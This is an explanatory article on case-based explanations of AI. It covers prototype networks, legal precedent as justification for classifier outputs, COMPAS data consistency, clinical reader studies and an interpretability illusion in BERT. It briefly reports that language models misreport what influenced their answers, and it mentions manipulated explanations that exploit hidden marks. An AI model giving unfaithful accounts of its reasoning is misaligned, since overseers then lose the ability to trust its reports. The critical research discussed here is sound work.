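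Karolczak and Stefanowski accept that the claimed cognitive benefits are "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings". They also note that people can't take in a table row with 500 columns at a glance, as they can a picture. They therefore recommend prototypes made of a few related values, such as a large, recently built home near a city centre. Few networks can learn such prototypes, so for now their argument is a proposal about what to build.

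### Teaching models what people find similar

If a model's similarity ratings differ from people's, one remedy is to train the model on human judgements. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) compared many image networks with people's answers to odd-one-out questions. Larger networks did not match people's answers noticeably better, but the training data and the training objective made a considerable difference. A linear transformation, which stretches some directions of latent space and shrinks others, brought the networks much closer to human judgements, including on datasets not used to fit it.

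In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues fitted a model to human similarity judgements, used it to produce a much larger set of humanlike judgements, and fine-tuned other image networks on that set. The networks then matched people better on several similarity tasks, generalised better, and coped better with pictures unlike their training data. Human similarity judgements therefore seem to contain information useful for more than explanations.

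In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023), Liu, Tian and colleagues applied the idea directly to exemplars by training networks on both class labels and people's judgments of which of two pictures was more like a third. People found the nearest examples from these networks more similar to the new picture than those from networks trained on labels alone. The examples also improved people's accuracy at telling butterflies from moths by 17.8 per cent and at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays by 13.2 per cent.

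These are real benefits for someone who wants useful examples. Whether human judgements make an explanation more faithful depends first on where they enter the system. They might affect only the display. In Baniecki and Biecek's experiment, a classifier matched a Least Auklet's eye with a car's headlight. A designer could add a separate, human-aligned search that replaced the headlight with the most similar bird's eye in the training set. People would find the explanation far more convincing, but it would be false, because the network compared the auklet's eye with the headlight.

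Alternatively, human judgements can shape the encoder that the classifier itself uses, as in a prototype network trained on both labels and similarity ratings. This changes the network's reasoning along with the explanation. The pictures it matches should resemble each other more often, which fixes a fault in ProtoPNet. But even when the network agrees with people about which pictures are similar, its reasons may differ from theirs.

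In a hypothetical case, people rate four training photographs of birds 4, 3, 2 and 1 for their likeness to a new one, and two networks both give them similarity scores of 6, 4, 2 and 1. The first network responds to plumage and the second to traces of image compression, which vary with plumage because the photographs of each species come from a different website. Both networks rank the photographs in the same order as people do, and users would find their explanations equally plausible. If someone saved the new photograph again with different compression, the first network's scores would barely change, but the second's would fall sharply. Collecting more similarity ratings for the original photographs would not reveal this difference.

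## Legal precedent: how a cited case can justify a decision without describing how it was reached

Courts also cite earlier cases to support their decisions, but a precedent has a different purpose from a prototype. A lawyer who cites a precedent is arguing that a decision is right, and the argument can be sound however the judge reached the decision. Some researchers in AI and law want to defend models' outputs in the same way.

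A court can follow a relevant precedent and reach the same result, or distinguish it by naming a difference between the two cases that justifies a different result. A court with enough authority can also overrule the precedent, which then no longer binds anyone. Courts normally publish their reasons, and the losing side can contest those reasons on appeal, for instance by arguing that the difference the court named is irrelevant.

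The principle of stare decisis requires courts to decide similar cases similarly. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) points out that the principle doesn't define similarity, which in law can depend on the result someone wants.

### Arguing with factors

In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, the first computer program to reason with actual legal precedents. It dealt with trade secret disputes, in which one company accuses another of misusing confidential information. HYPO compared cases along dimensions, which are facts that strengthen one side as they increase or decrease. For example, a company's claim gets weaker the more often it has disclosed its secret to outsiders. To produce an argument, the program cited the best precedent for one side, answered for the other side, and then gave the first side's rebuttal.

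Ashley and Vincent Aleven later built CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases. It replaced dimensions with factors, which Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, defines as tentative reasons for or against a conclusion. CATO had 13 factors for each side. Factors for the plaintiff include the defendant bribing an employee and the plaintiff taking security measures. One factor for the defendant is that anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart.

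Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, discusses an example with two precedents and a new case.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | security measures, deception | disclosed to outsiders, obtainable elsewhere | plaintiff |
| NoMeasures | bribery | disclosed to outsiders, obtainable elsewhere | defendant |
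| Bribed | security measures, bribery | disclosed to outsiders, open to reverse engineering | undecided |

In Bribed, the plaintiff cites Deceived because the plaintiffs in both cases took security measures and had disclosed information to outsiders. The defendant distinguishes Deceived on the grounds that nobody deceived anyone in Bribed and that the product can be reverse-engineered. The defendant also cites NoMeasures as a counterexample, since it too involved bribery and disclosure. The plaintiff replies that bribery is as improper as deception, that the information in Deceived was no better protected, since people could get it elsewhere, and that the plaintiff in NoMeasures had taken no security measures.

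Each of these moves is a claim about the cases rather than about how the judge will think, and the other side can dispute it.

### When a precedent leaves no choice

In 2011 the philosopher John Horty gave a formal account of when earlier decisions settle a new case. Suppose a bank has decided one loan application, granting a loan to someone with an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000. Everyone agrees that higher income and lower debts count in an applicant's favour.

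A second applicant has an income of 45,000 and debts of 8,000. This applicant is at least as strong as the first in both respects, so the bank must grant this loan too. This is the a fortiori constraint. A third applicant has an income of 45,000 and debts of 12,000, which is better on income but worse on debt than the first. The first loan doesn't settle this application, so the bank may grant or refuse it. That decision will also bind the bank in later cases. If it refuses, it must also refuse anyone who earns no more than 45,000 and owes at least 12,000.

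Now suppose the bank refuses the second applicant. By the same rule, it would then have to refuse everyone who is no stronger, including the first applicant, who got a loan. The two decisions contradict each other, and the second applicant can prove this without knowing how the bank reached them. The bank can reverse the refusal, overrule the first loan as a mistake, or distinguish the two cases by a fact outside the two figures, such as a recent bankruptcy. The constraint therefore depends on which facts the parties compare and on their agreement about which way each fact counts.

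In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) use another trade-secrets example to set out the two versions of Horty's account. In one precedent, the defendant had deceived the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. The plaintiff won even though the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The court gave the deception as its reason.

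A new case might involve deception, information obtainable elsewhere and no security measures. Under the result model, the court can decide for either side, because the precedent shows only that deception and security measures together outweighed the defendant's factors. Under the reason model, the plaintiff must win, because the earlier court's stated reason, deception, was enough on its own to outweigh those factors.

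The reason a court states can therefore make a precedent cover later cases that lack some of the original facts. Bench-Capon's example is a 1987 Alabama case about the recipe for a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade. The plaintiff had kept the recipe secret, and the drink was unique. The court held that a recipe can be a trade secret even if others could easily duplicate it, and didn't mention the drink's uniqueness in that part of its reasoning. Bench-Capon concludes that a later plaintiff whose product isn't unique can also rely on the case.

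*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers who treat training examples as precedents use the result model because training data contain labels but no reasons.

### Training data as decided cases

In 2022 Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma used Horty's theory to justify the outputs of any classifier that chooses between two labels. In their method, the classifier takes the place of the court, each row of training data gives the facts of a decided case, and the row's label is the verdict. The method uses statistics to determine which label each feature supports. For example, if people with more previous offences reoffended more often, a higher number of offences counts towards "will reoffend".

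The method then builds an argument about the classifier's output, much as HYPO did. Peters, Bex and Prakken, in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (August 2026), illustrate it with an invented model that labels an incident with three casualties and simple weapons as terrorism. The proponent of the label cites a training example of terrorism with 15 casualties and sophisticated weapons. The opponent objects that fewer casualties make the new incident a weaker case of terrorism. The proponent answers that the simple weapons make up for the lower casualty count, because the illustration assumes that sophisticated weapons point to organised crime. If the opponent cites a similar incident with the other label, the proponent can argue that, after such adjustments, no relevant difference remains between the first precedent and the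 new incident. The user sees the exchange as a diagram.

The method needs the training data and the output, but no access to the classifier. In its original form it gives users a justification for every output, because the proponent may claim that something makes up for a weakness without naming what it is. The same procedure would have justified the opposite label if the classifier had given it, so the justification provides no evidence about how the classifier works.

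A precedent is a much better argument for an output when it is strict, meaning the new case is at least as strong as the cited one in every respect, but even a strict precedent doesn't show how the output was computed. For example, the same precedent could justify a loan from two banks whose software uses different rules. One bank's software grants a loan if income minus twice the debt is at least 20,000, and the other's grants one if income minus three times the debt is at least 10,000.

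| Income and debt | First bank's result | Second bank's result |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 and 10,000 | 20,000, granted | 10,000, granted |
| 45,000 and 8,000 | 29,000, granted | 21,000, granted |
| 45,000 and 12,000 | 21,000, granted | 9,000, refused |

The first loan justifies the second equally well at both banks, even though their formulas differ and neither uses the first loan. Deleting that loan from the records would change no result. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that a set of cases is consistent if and only if some classifier that always satisfies the a fortiori constraint would decide all of them as the court did. Usually many different classifiers would, and the model in use may not be one of them, because it may violate the constraint on inputs that nobody has tried.

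*Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) lists how justification differs from explanation as an open question. The loan example suggests that a justification shows that an output fits with earlier decisions, while an explanation, in the sense of the faithfulness tests, identifies what produced the output.

Some changes would tie the case-based argument more closely to the model. Van Woerkom and colleagues suggest using the classifier to determine whether each feature counts for or against an outcome. Peters and colleagues use estimates of how much each feature matters to a classifier to decide which strengths can make up for which weaknesses. The argument then contains some information about how the model uses features, but still no evidence that the cited case affected the output.

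Bench-Capon objects instead that the arguments include implausible moves. In Bribed, the plaintiff can answer the lack of deception by pointing to the bribery. The method also lets the plaintiff answer that the information in Deceived was obtainable elsewhere, which has nothing to do with whether the defendant behaved improperly. The diagram shows both answers, and the user has to know enough law to see which is better. Bench-Capon proposes grouping factors by legal issue, so that a factor can answer only another factor on the same issue. CATO did something similar, but such grouping takes expert knowledge of the field, which a table of training data doesn't contain.

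### How consistent real data are

Training examples that serve as precedents should not contradict each other too often. Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how often they do in several datasets. They counted a case as inconsistent if another case with the opposite label would, as a precedent, require it to have that label instead. They determined the direction of each feature first from its individual correlation with the label, and then from a logistic regression, which considers all the features together.

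| Dataset | Cases | Consistent (correlation) | Consistent (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| University admissions | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Customers leaving a telephone company | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| Invented welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |

The last dataset covers Florida defendants assessed by COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published the data in 2016. The labels in this test record whether each person reoffended within two years, not what COMPAS predicted.

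Two cases account for much of the inconsistency. In one, a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences did not reoffend. Treated as a precedent, his case requires the label "did not reoffend" for 1,765 people who did. In the other, a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences reoffended, and her case requires the label "reoffended" for 2,296 people who did not.

Van Woerkom and colleagues argue that reoffending doesn't follow precedent, since one woman's crime places no obligation on anyone else. They tested this on a smaller version of the data, which contained only age and previous offences and was 4.2 per cent consistent. When they relabelled the data using a simple rule that classes the youngest people and those with the most previous offences as high-risk, consistency rose to 100 per cent.

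Many datasets record events rather than decisions, which is a serious problem for treating training data as decided cases. For instance, a bank's data may show who repaid a loan. If one borrower with a low income and large debts happened to repay, that doesn't oblige the bank to lend to everyone who is better off.

Decisions can look inconsistent even when they follow a clear rule. A fixed formula determines every label for the invented welfare benefit, which helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. But the hospital must be near if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient, so a greater distance supports some claims and counts against others. When the researchers removed distance, patient type and the pensioner's sex, and adjusted the rule to match, consistency rose to 100 per cent.

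A high consistency figure can also be misleading, because cases that rarely determine one another's labels have few opportunities to conflict. With regression, the telephone data are 95.6 per cent consistent, but for 6,009 of the 7,010 customers, no other customer's case requires their label.

A second paper, *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024), examined COMPAS's own risk scores and found them only 0 to 14 per cent consistent, depending on the score and the method. The researchers think this is because ProPublica's data lack some of the program's inputs, such as information about drug problems. The developers describe the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum, which must obey the a fortiori constraint if all its inputs are known. Apparent contradictions may therefore be cases that COMPAS could distinguish by facts missing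 from the data.

COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on risk scores that the data do include. These recommendations were 84 per cent consistent with the program's raw scores and 100 per cent consistent with its decile scores, which rank each defendant from 1 to 10 against a reference group. Converting raw scores to decile scores should not remove contradictions, because if one defendant's raw scores are all at least as high as another's, the same should be true of their decile scores. The researchers found that the conversion was faulty. One defendant with a raw score of 0.14 had a decile score of 7, while another with a raw score of 0.11 had a decile score of 8.

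Van Woerkom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the conversion or in how someone had entered the data. Many earlier studies had used the decile scores, and as far as the researchers know, none had noticed the fault. Comparing cases can therefore reveal a fault without access to the program, even though it doesn't show how the program works.

### What a judge's opinion has to do with the decision

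Lawyers have long argued about whether judicial opinions describe how judges reach their decisions. The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s thought that the opinions often don't. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he would study a case and then wait for a hunch about the right answer. In *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), Jerome Frank argued that judges usually start from the conclusion they want and work backwards to the reasons. Karl Llewellyn added that lawyers learn to read precedents narrowly when they want to avoid them and broadly when they want to use them.

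A common reply accepts that this may be good psychology but separates how a judge discovers an answer from how the judge justifies it. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom drew this distinction in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). Scientists make a similar distinction. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence for it.

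On this view, an opinion matters because of its effect on later cases. Suppose a judge finds for a plaintiff out of sympathy but writes that deception outweighs disclosure to outsiders. Lower courts must apply that stated reason, even though sympathy caused the decision. A higher court can reject it, and the same judge will have to deal with it when a less likeable plaintiff relies on it.

The reply works only if having to give reasons rules out some decisions. If a competent lawyer can find good precedents for either side, an opinion gives the loser little reason to accept the result. Bench-Capon also notes that real courts may not respect the formal constraint.

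Peters and colleagues measured something similar in data, using a stricter version of Prakken and Ratsma's method that requires the proponent to name strengths that outweigh each weakness. Even so, they found winning arguments for both labels in 86 per cent of the COMPAS cases, and in 97 per cent with a simpler way of weighing the features. For university admissions, the figures were 12 and 25 per cent. A defendant who is given a precedent for "will reoffend" would want to know whether an equally good one supported the opposite prediction.

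### Whether the reply works for a model

An ordinary classifier produces a label without giving a reason. If separate software adds a precedent afterwards, that precedent doesn't constrain the classifier, which computes its next output from its weights even if the result contradicts the last one. A developer can also retrain the classifier, and the same applicant might then get a different answer without anyone overruling the earlier decision.

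The training labels aren't the classifier's own decisions, and most classifiers get some of their training examples wrong, so they would depart from some "precedents" without distinguishing them. A successful objection to a judge's reasoning can reverse the judgment, but an objection to the argument added to a classifier's output doesn't change that output.

Language models can write opinions that give reasons and cite cases. But the leading models that Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested were poor at reporting what had influenced their answers, and nothing requires a model to apply its stated reason in the next conversation. A model's opinion may therefore neither explain accurately what caused its answer nor bind later decisions as a judgment does.

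The reply does work for institutions. A bank can adopt the cited case as its own reason for a decision and commit to treating later applicants consistently with it. The bank's own past decisions would suit this purpose better than the training data, and Peters and colleagues note that the method can use such an archive. The bank would check each new output against the archive and, if the two conflicted, would have to change the output, explain the difference or admit an earlier mistake. The cited case would then bind the bank much as a precedent does, whatever the software had computed. The binding force would come from the bank's commitment and from other people's ability to hold it to that commitment, so a list of similar past cases without these commits no one to anything, though it may look like legal reasoning.

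### Comparing models' precedents with judges'

Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, asked whether models that predict court decisions rely on the same precedents as judges. They trained four classifiers on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Each predicts from the facts of a case which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court found a state had violated. They then used influence functions to estimate how much each of more than 8,000 training cases affected each prediction.

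They classified precedents in two ways. A precedent is applied if it has the same outcome as the new case and distinguished if it has the opposite outcome. It is positive if the court found a violation and negative if the court rejected the claim. For each combination, they made a narrow list of the precedents judges had cited and a broad list of all earlier cases with the same claims. The table shows the rank correlation between influence and each type of precedent for the classifier with the highest correlations.

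| Type of precedent | Number cited | Correlation | Number with the same claims | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied, positive | 2,012 | 0.013 | 643,377 | 0.180 |
| Applied, negative | 296 | 0.003 | 129,239 | 0.027 |
| Distinguished, positive | 114 | −0.003 | 54,099 | −0.026 |
| Distinguished, negative | 79 | −0.002 | 30,203 | −0.023 |

Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the models use precedent differently from judges. More accurate models did not use it more like judges do. Treating rejected claims as a separate outcome made two of the classifiers slightly more accurate than their simpler counterparts, but their overall correlation with precedent was about 0.085, compared with 0.137 and 0.157 for the simpler ones.

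The near-zero figures for cited cases are weaker evidence than they seem. When a category is very rare, its rank correlation with a score can't come close to 1. In the first row, cited cases make up at most about 0.3 per cent of all pairs of training and test cases. If the researchers calculated the correlation over all those pairs, as seems likely, even a model whose most influential cases were exactly those that judges cited would have scored less than 0.1. The correlation for the broad list is about 14 times higher, but that list is also about 320 times longer, which alone could raise the maximum possible correlation up to 18-fold.

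The highest correlation, 0.180, is also poor evidence of legal reasoning. It shows that training cases with the same claims and outcome tend to influence a prediction more. That would be true of most classifiers, since examples with the same label generally push a prediction in the same direction.

Distinguished precedents are even harder to detect. A judge distinguishes a case by explaining why it doesn't apply, and an influence score doesn't include that explanation. Giving more weight to a similar case with the opposite outcome may well increase the model's error on the new case, even if the model has learned the relevant difference. The negative correlations are therefore consistent with poor legal reasoning but don't prove it.

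Another problem with comparing influence scores to citations is that the scores estimate what caused a model's output, while citations are part of a judge's justification. If legal realists are right, citations are an unreliable guide to what moved the judges, so a model's scores could differ from the citations even if the model decides in a similar way to judges. A fairer comparison between judges and models would compare either the causes of their decisions or their justifications.

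The training data has the same problem. Valvoda and Cotterell warn that a court writes its statement of the facts after the decision, to justify it, and that the statement contains superficial signs of the outcome. A classifier may then predict the result from how the court presented the facts. The two suggest training on the briefs that lawyers submit before the decision, and building models that must explicitly select the precedents on which they base a prediction.

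### Letting the precedents decide

A cited case can both justify an output and help to produce it if the system decides by precedent. The Dutch police use Horty's model this way in a system that helps staff identify fraudulent web shops. If past cases settle how a new shop should be classified, the case that settles it is also the reason for the system's answer.

In a 2026 paper, Peters and colleagues turned Prakken and Ratsma's method into a classifier of this kind. It looks for a winning argument for each label. If only one label has a winning argument, the classifier chooses that label. Otherwise, it chooses whichever of the two labels is more common in the data.

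| Dataset | Cases where only one label has a winning argument | Accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| University admissions | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Telephone customers | 71% | 77% | 73% |
| Terrorist incidents (suicide attack or not) | 76% | 95% | 95% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 14% | 67% | 66% |

The classifier's overall accuracy is close to that of ordinary classifiers, but on three of the datasets it is hardly better than always choosing the more common label. It does better where the precedents support only one label. In those COMPAS cases it was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a random forest, a standard black-box method. Where the precedents support both labels or neither, the fallback rule determines the output, so citing a case as the explanation would be misleading.

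The arguments are usually short, but on COMPAS they averaged 72 branches and had up to 1,093. Peters and colleagues also acknowledge that their system still contains a black box, because an ordinary classifier determines how it weighs the features. A defendant could see which past case decided the matter and which strengths outweighed which weaknesses, but would have to take those weights on trust.

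## High-stakes use: what clinicians, auditors and affected people can do with cited cases

If a bank commits itself to a cited case, that use of the case doesn't depend on how the bank's software works, but other uses do. People who oversee an AI system in a hospital, bank or public office may want a cited case for any of four purposes.

| Job | What the overseer does with the case | Must the case have affected the output? |
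|---|---|---|
| Catch a wrong decision | Compares it with the new case and judges the answer afresh | No, a relevant case with a reliable label is enough |
| Find a systematic fault | Infers from it what the model relies on | Yes |
| Correct the model | Removes or changes whatever the case stands for | Yes |
| Contest a decision | Argues that a similar person got a different result, or that the model used an improper reason | Only for the second argument |

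### Catching a wrong decision

The largest gain reported for a prototype network in medicine comes from brain monitoring in intensive care. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) present their network in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2024. The network classifies 50-second electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) as seizures, one of four other potentially harmful patterns, or "other", by comparing each recording with 45 prototypes. Each prototype is the encoding of a real recording, and 15 of them represent patterns that lie between two classes.

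Eight people with medical backgrounds, none of them EEG experts, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. The order of the two sessions was random. Average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 per cent with help, and every participant improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

The help consisted of one comparable prototype and a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six classes. Participants always saw both together, so the study can't show whether the prototype added anything to the chart. One participant found it "useful to have the probabilities", while another thought the AI was weakest at finding comparable recordings, which gives some reason to doubt that the prototype helped. The study is also a weak test of whether anyone could catch the network's mistakes, because the researchers chose recordings on which experts largely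 agreed.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians' use of a model with and without explanations. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and also saw prototypes and heatmaps in the third.

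| What the clinicians saw | Average error (days) | Confidence (1 to 5) | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 | 3.18 | 35% |
| Image and model's estimate | 15.7 | 3.33 | 70% |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 | 3.39 | 73% |

The estimate alone accounts for 7.8 of the 9.2 days of improvement. The further 1.4 days gained with explanations were not statistically significant (p = 0.6), although ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also used a test meant for separate groups, which is usually less sensitive when the same people take part in both stages. But everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of that gain.

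The explanations made clinicians slightly more confident, but did not significantly change how often they followed the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit.

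The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. Sonographers also don't normally estimate age by eye. The study is therefore better evidence of whether explanations persuade people to follow a better model than of whether they help people resist a wrong answer.

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to judge whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. For a third of the nodules, they saw only the model's prediction. For another third, they also saw scores for features such as roundness and edge sharpness, and for the rest they saw the scores and a prototype for each feature. Half of the predictions in each set were wrong.

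Radiologists did best with the prototypes when the model was right and worst with them when it was wrong. Seeing only the scores made little difference when the model was wrong. Radiologists also tended to be more confident in the wrong predictions when they were given more explanation. Some of this could be due to chance or to harder cases, since there were only six readers and each set had different nodules, and Gallée and colleagues report it only in graphs. But it fits with HIVE, where people accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions.

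In this study, the network finds the closest stored prototype for each feature and calculates the diagnosis from those prototypes' vectors, as Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Proto-Caps*. A prototype can therefore contribute to a wrong diagnosis and still help persuade a doctor that the diagnosis is right.

Studies that include a prediction-only group can detect a benefit from explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8 per cent with explained predictions and 79.1 per cent with predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps, so the result doesn't carry over to cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, reports that tests with readers of any kind are still uncommon in mammography. In the electrocardiogram study by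 Song and colleagues, the medical students didn't use the matches to make a diagnosis.

The evidence that cases help is better when there is no classifier to explain. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested a search tool that finds past MRI scans similar to a new one and shows their confirmed diagnoses. Each of 36 radiologists diagnosed eight patients, four with the tool and four without, and could use Google and medical reference sites throughout. Accuracy was 73.6 per cent with the tool and 63.2 per cent without it (p = 0.049), and reading took about the same time.

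This comparison is a fairer test of cases than the EEG study, because radiologists in the control condition could look up examples in the usual way. But the tool ranks possible conditions by image similarity, so the top of its list may act as a suggested diagnosis. It could also mislead radiologists, whose accuracy on three of the 48 patients fell from two-thirds without the tool to zero with it. A smaller study of lung scans, *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, found a rise in accuracy from 35.7 to 53.6 per cent that was not statistically significant.

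The radiologists in these two studies needed the diagnosis attached to the old scan to be right, but they didn't need to know why the software rated two scans as similar. *Mind the gap*, an article on such tools in radiology, recommends confirming diagnoses by tissue analysis, genetic testing or another accepted standard, since even a very similar case can mislead without confirmation. A hospital that wants to use cases to check a classifier might therefore do better to retrieve them with a separate tool. If the classifier confuses two diseases because its encoder places them close together, its own prototypes are likely to repeat the mistake.

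### Finding a systematic fault

Similar cases selected by a separate program can't help someone find out whether a classifier relies on the wrong thing, because an odd case among them may reveal a fault in that program rather than in the classifier.

Prototypes that are part of the model can expose a real fault in it. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms. Its validation accuracy was good and gave no sign of a problem, but its similarity maps highlighted tissue unrelated to the mass. A radiologist can object to that without knowing how neural networks work.

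Their own network, IAIA-BL, first classifies the edge of a breast mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). It compares the image with 11 prototypes, and for each one it averages the highest 5 per cent of the similarity scores, where ProtoPNet keeps only the single highest. A second step turns the three edge scores into a score for malignancy:

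malignancy = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

During training, a penalty discourages prototypes from responding outside the region that a radiologist has marked as relevant. Only 30 images needed detailed markings. In the trained network, 94 per cent of the most highlighted pixels fell within the area of the mass, compared with 51 per cent for ProtoPNet. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.951 for telling the edge types apart, and ProtoPNet scored 0.911. With only 78 test images, that difference could easily be luck.

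The formula is also open to inspection. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* that indistinct edges moderately increase the network's estimate of malignancy, but the published formula gives indistinct edges a negative weight. Anyone can spot this mismatch by reading one line, without looking at any prototypes.

Moffett and colleagues tested the networks on mammograms from Emory University and from iCAD, a mammography software company. The original images came from Duke University. "Inside the box" is the share of the most highlighted pixels within a box drawn around the mass.

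| Source of images | Edge score, IAIA-BL | Edge score, ProtoPNet | Inside the box, IAIA-BL | Inside the box, ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 0.95 | 0.92 | 94% | 56% |
| Emory | 0.63 | 0.65 | 100% | 77% |
| iCAD (spiculated or not) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 92% | 55% |

On images from outside Duke, IAIA-BL was no better than ProtoPNet at recognising edges, although its maps still fell on the mass. At Emory it scored 0.50 for indistinct edges, the same as guessing. Part of the drop in performance may come from the labels, because one radiologist judged all the edges at Duke and several judged them elsewhere. The boxes at Emory were also looser, which makes it easier for a large share of a map to fall inside them.

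Moffett and colleagues conclude that interpretability can generalise even when performance doesn't, and that the background can't have caused IAIA-BL's failures. The second conclusion goes too far. Their measure uses an enlarged grid of similarity scores, and a cell that lies over the mass can still contain information from the tissue around it. Training also penalised the network for highlighting anything outside the mass, so a well-placed map partly shows that the penalty worked. The results do establish that a radiologist at Emory could have seen every highlight in the right place while the network was close to guessing.

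Barnett and colleagues left a study of IAIA-BL with radiologists to future work, and Moffett and colleagues evaluated only the networks. It is not yet known whether IAIA-BL's prototypes help anyone decide on a biopsy.

### Correcting a model through its prototypes

The penalty in IAIA-BL requires a radiologist to draw on images. Bontempelli and colleagues proposed an easier method in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). A person looks at the image patches that a prototype responds to and says whether it has picked up a confounder, a feature that coincides with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Further training then penalises the network for responding to rejected patches and rewards it for keeping approved prototypes.

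They tried this on bird photographs with coloured squares added to some species, on birds with telltale backgrounds, and on chest X-rays. The method outperformed earlier ways of correcting such networks and needed much less annotation. In an online experiment, people without special training gave feedback good enough to remove confounders. Elhadri and colleagues describe a related method, which trains a reward model on people's preferences and uses it to reweight, reselect and retrain prototypes. They point out that both methods depend on each prototype representing one thing. A person can't sensibly approve or reject a prototype that responds to a bird's wing in some photographs and to a branch in others.

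Editing a model to correct it also tests the explanation. For example, a chest X-ray classifier might have a prototype that seems to respond to a hospital's text label in the corner of the image. For one patient, the classifier scores "pneumonia" 3 points above "healthy", and the prototype contributes 5 points to that lead. When an engineer sets the prototype's weights to zero and changes nothing else, "healthy" leads by 2 points and the diagnosis changes. The original diagnosis therefore depended on that prototype.

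The changed diagnosis doesn't prove that the prototype stood for the text label. To show that, the engineer would have to cover the label in some images and check that the prototype's score falls, or show that the edit mainly affects images with a label. Further training makes the evidence harder to interpret because it can also change the encoder and the other prototypes. For a fair comparison, the engineer would give a second copy of the network the same amount of training with randomly chosen prototypes rejected.

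An edit that changes nothing is weaker evidence, because other prototypes may carry the same information, as they did in Gautam and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment. Anyone who corrects a model this way has to retest it on images that separate the confounder from the real feature, because approving the remaining prototypes by eye isn't enough.

### Naming parts of a language model by their top examples

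Auditors of language models also use examples to look for faults, but these examples help explain a component of the model rather than a single output. The auditors run a large collection of text through the model, choose a neuron or other internal feature, and read the passages that activate it most strongly. If the top passages are all about court cases, they may label it a "court case" feature. The passages need not come from the training data.

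*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) shows how this can go wrong with BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly often shared an obvious pattern within one collection of text, but a different obvious pattern within another. The same happened with combinations of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of the model's internal vectors and partly to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

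Reading only the top examples would be risky even with a perfect collection. If a neuron is active in 50,000 passages and an auditor reads the top 20, the auditor is basing the label on 0.04 per cent of them. The other passages may have little to do with court cases, and together they may affect the model's outputs far more than the top 20 do. The patches that PIP-Net displays have the same weakness, which Baniecki and Biecek exploited with hidden marks.

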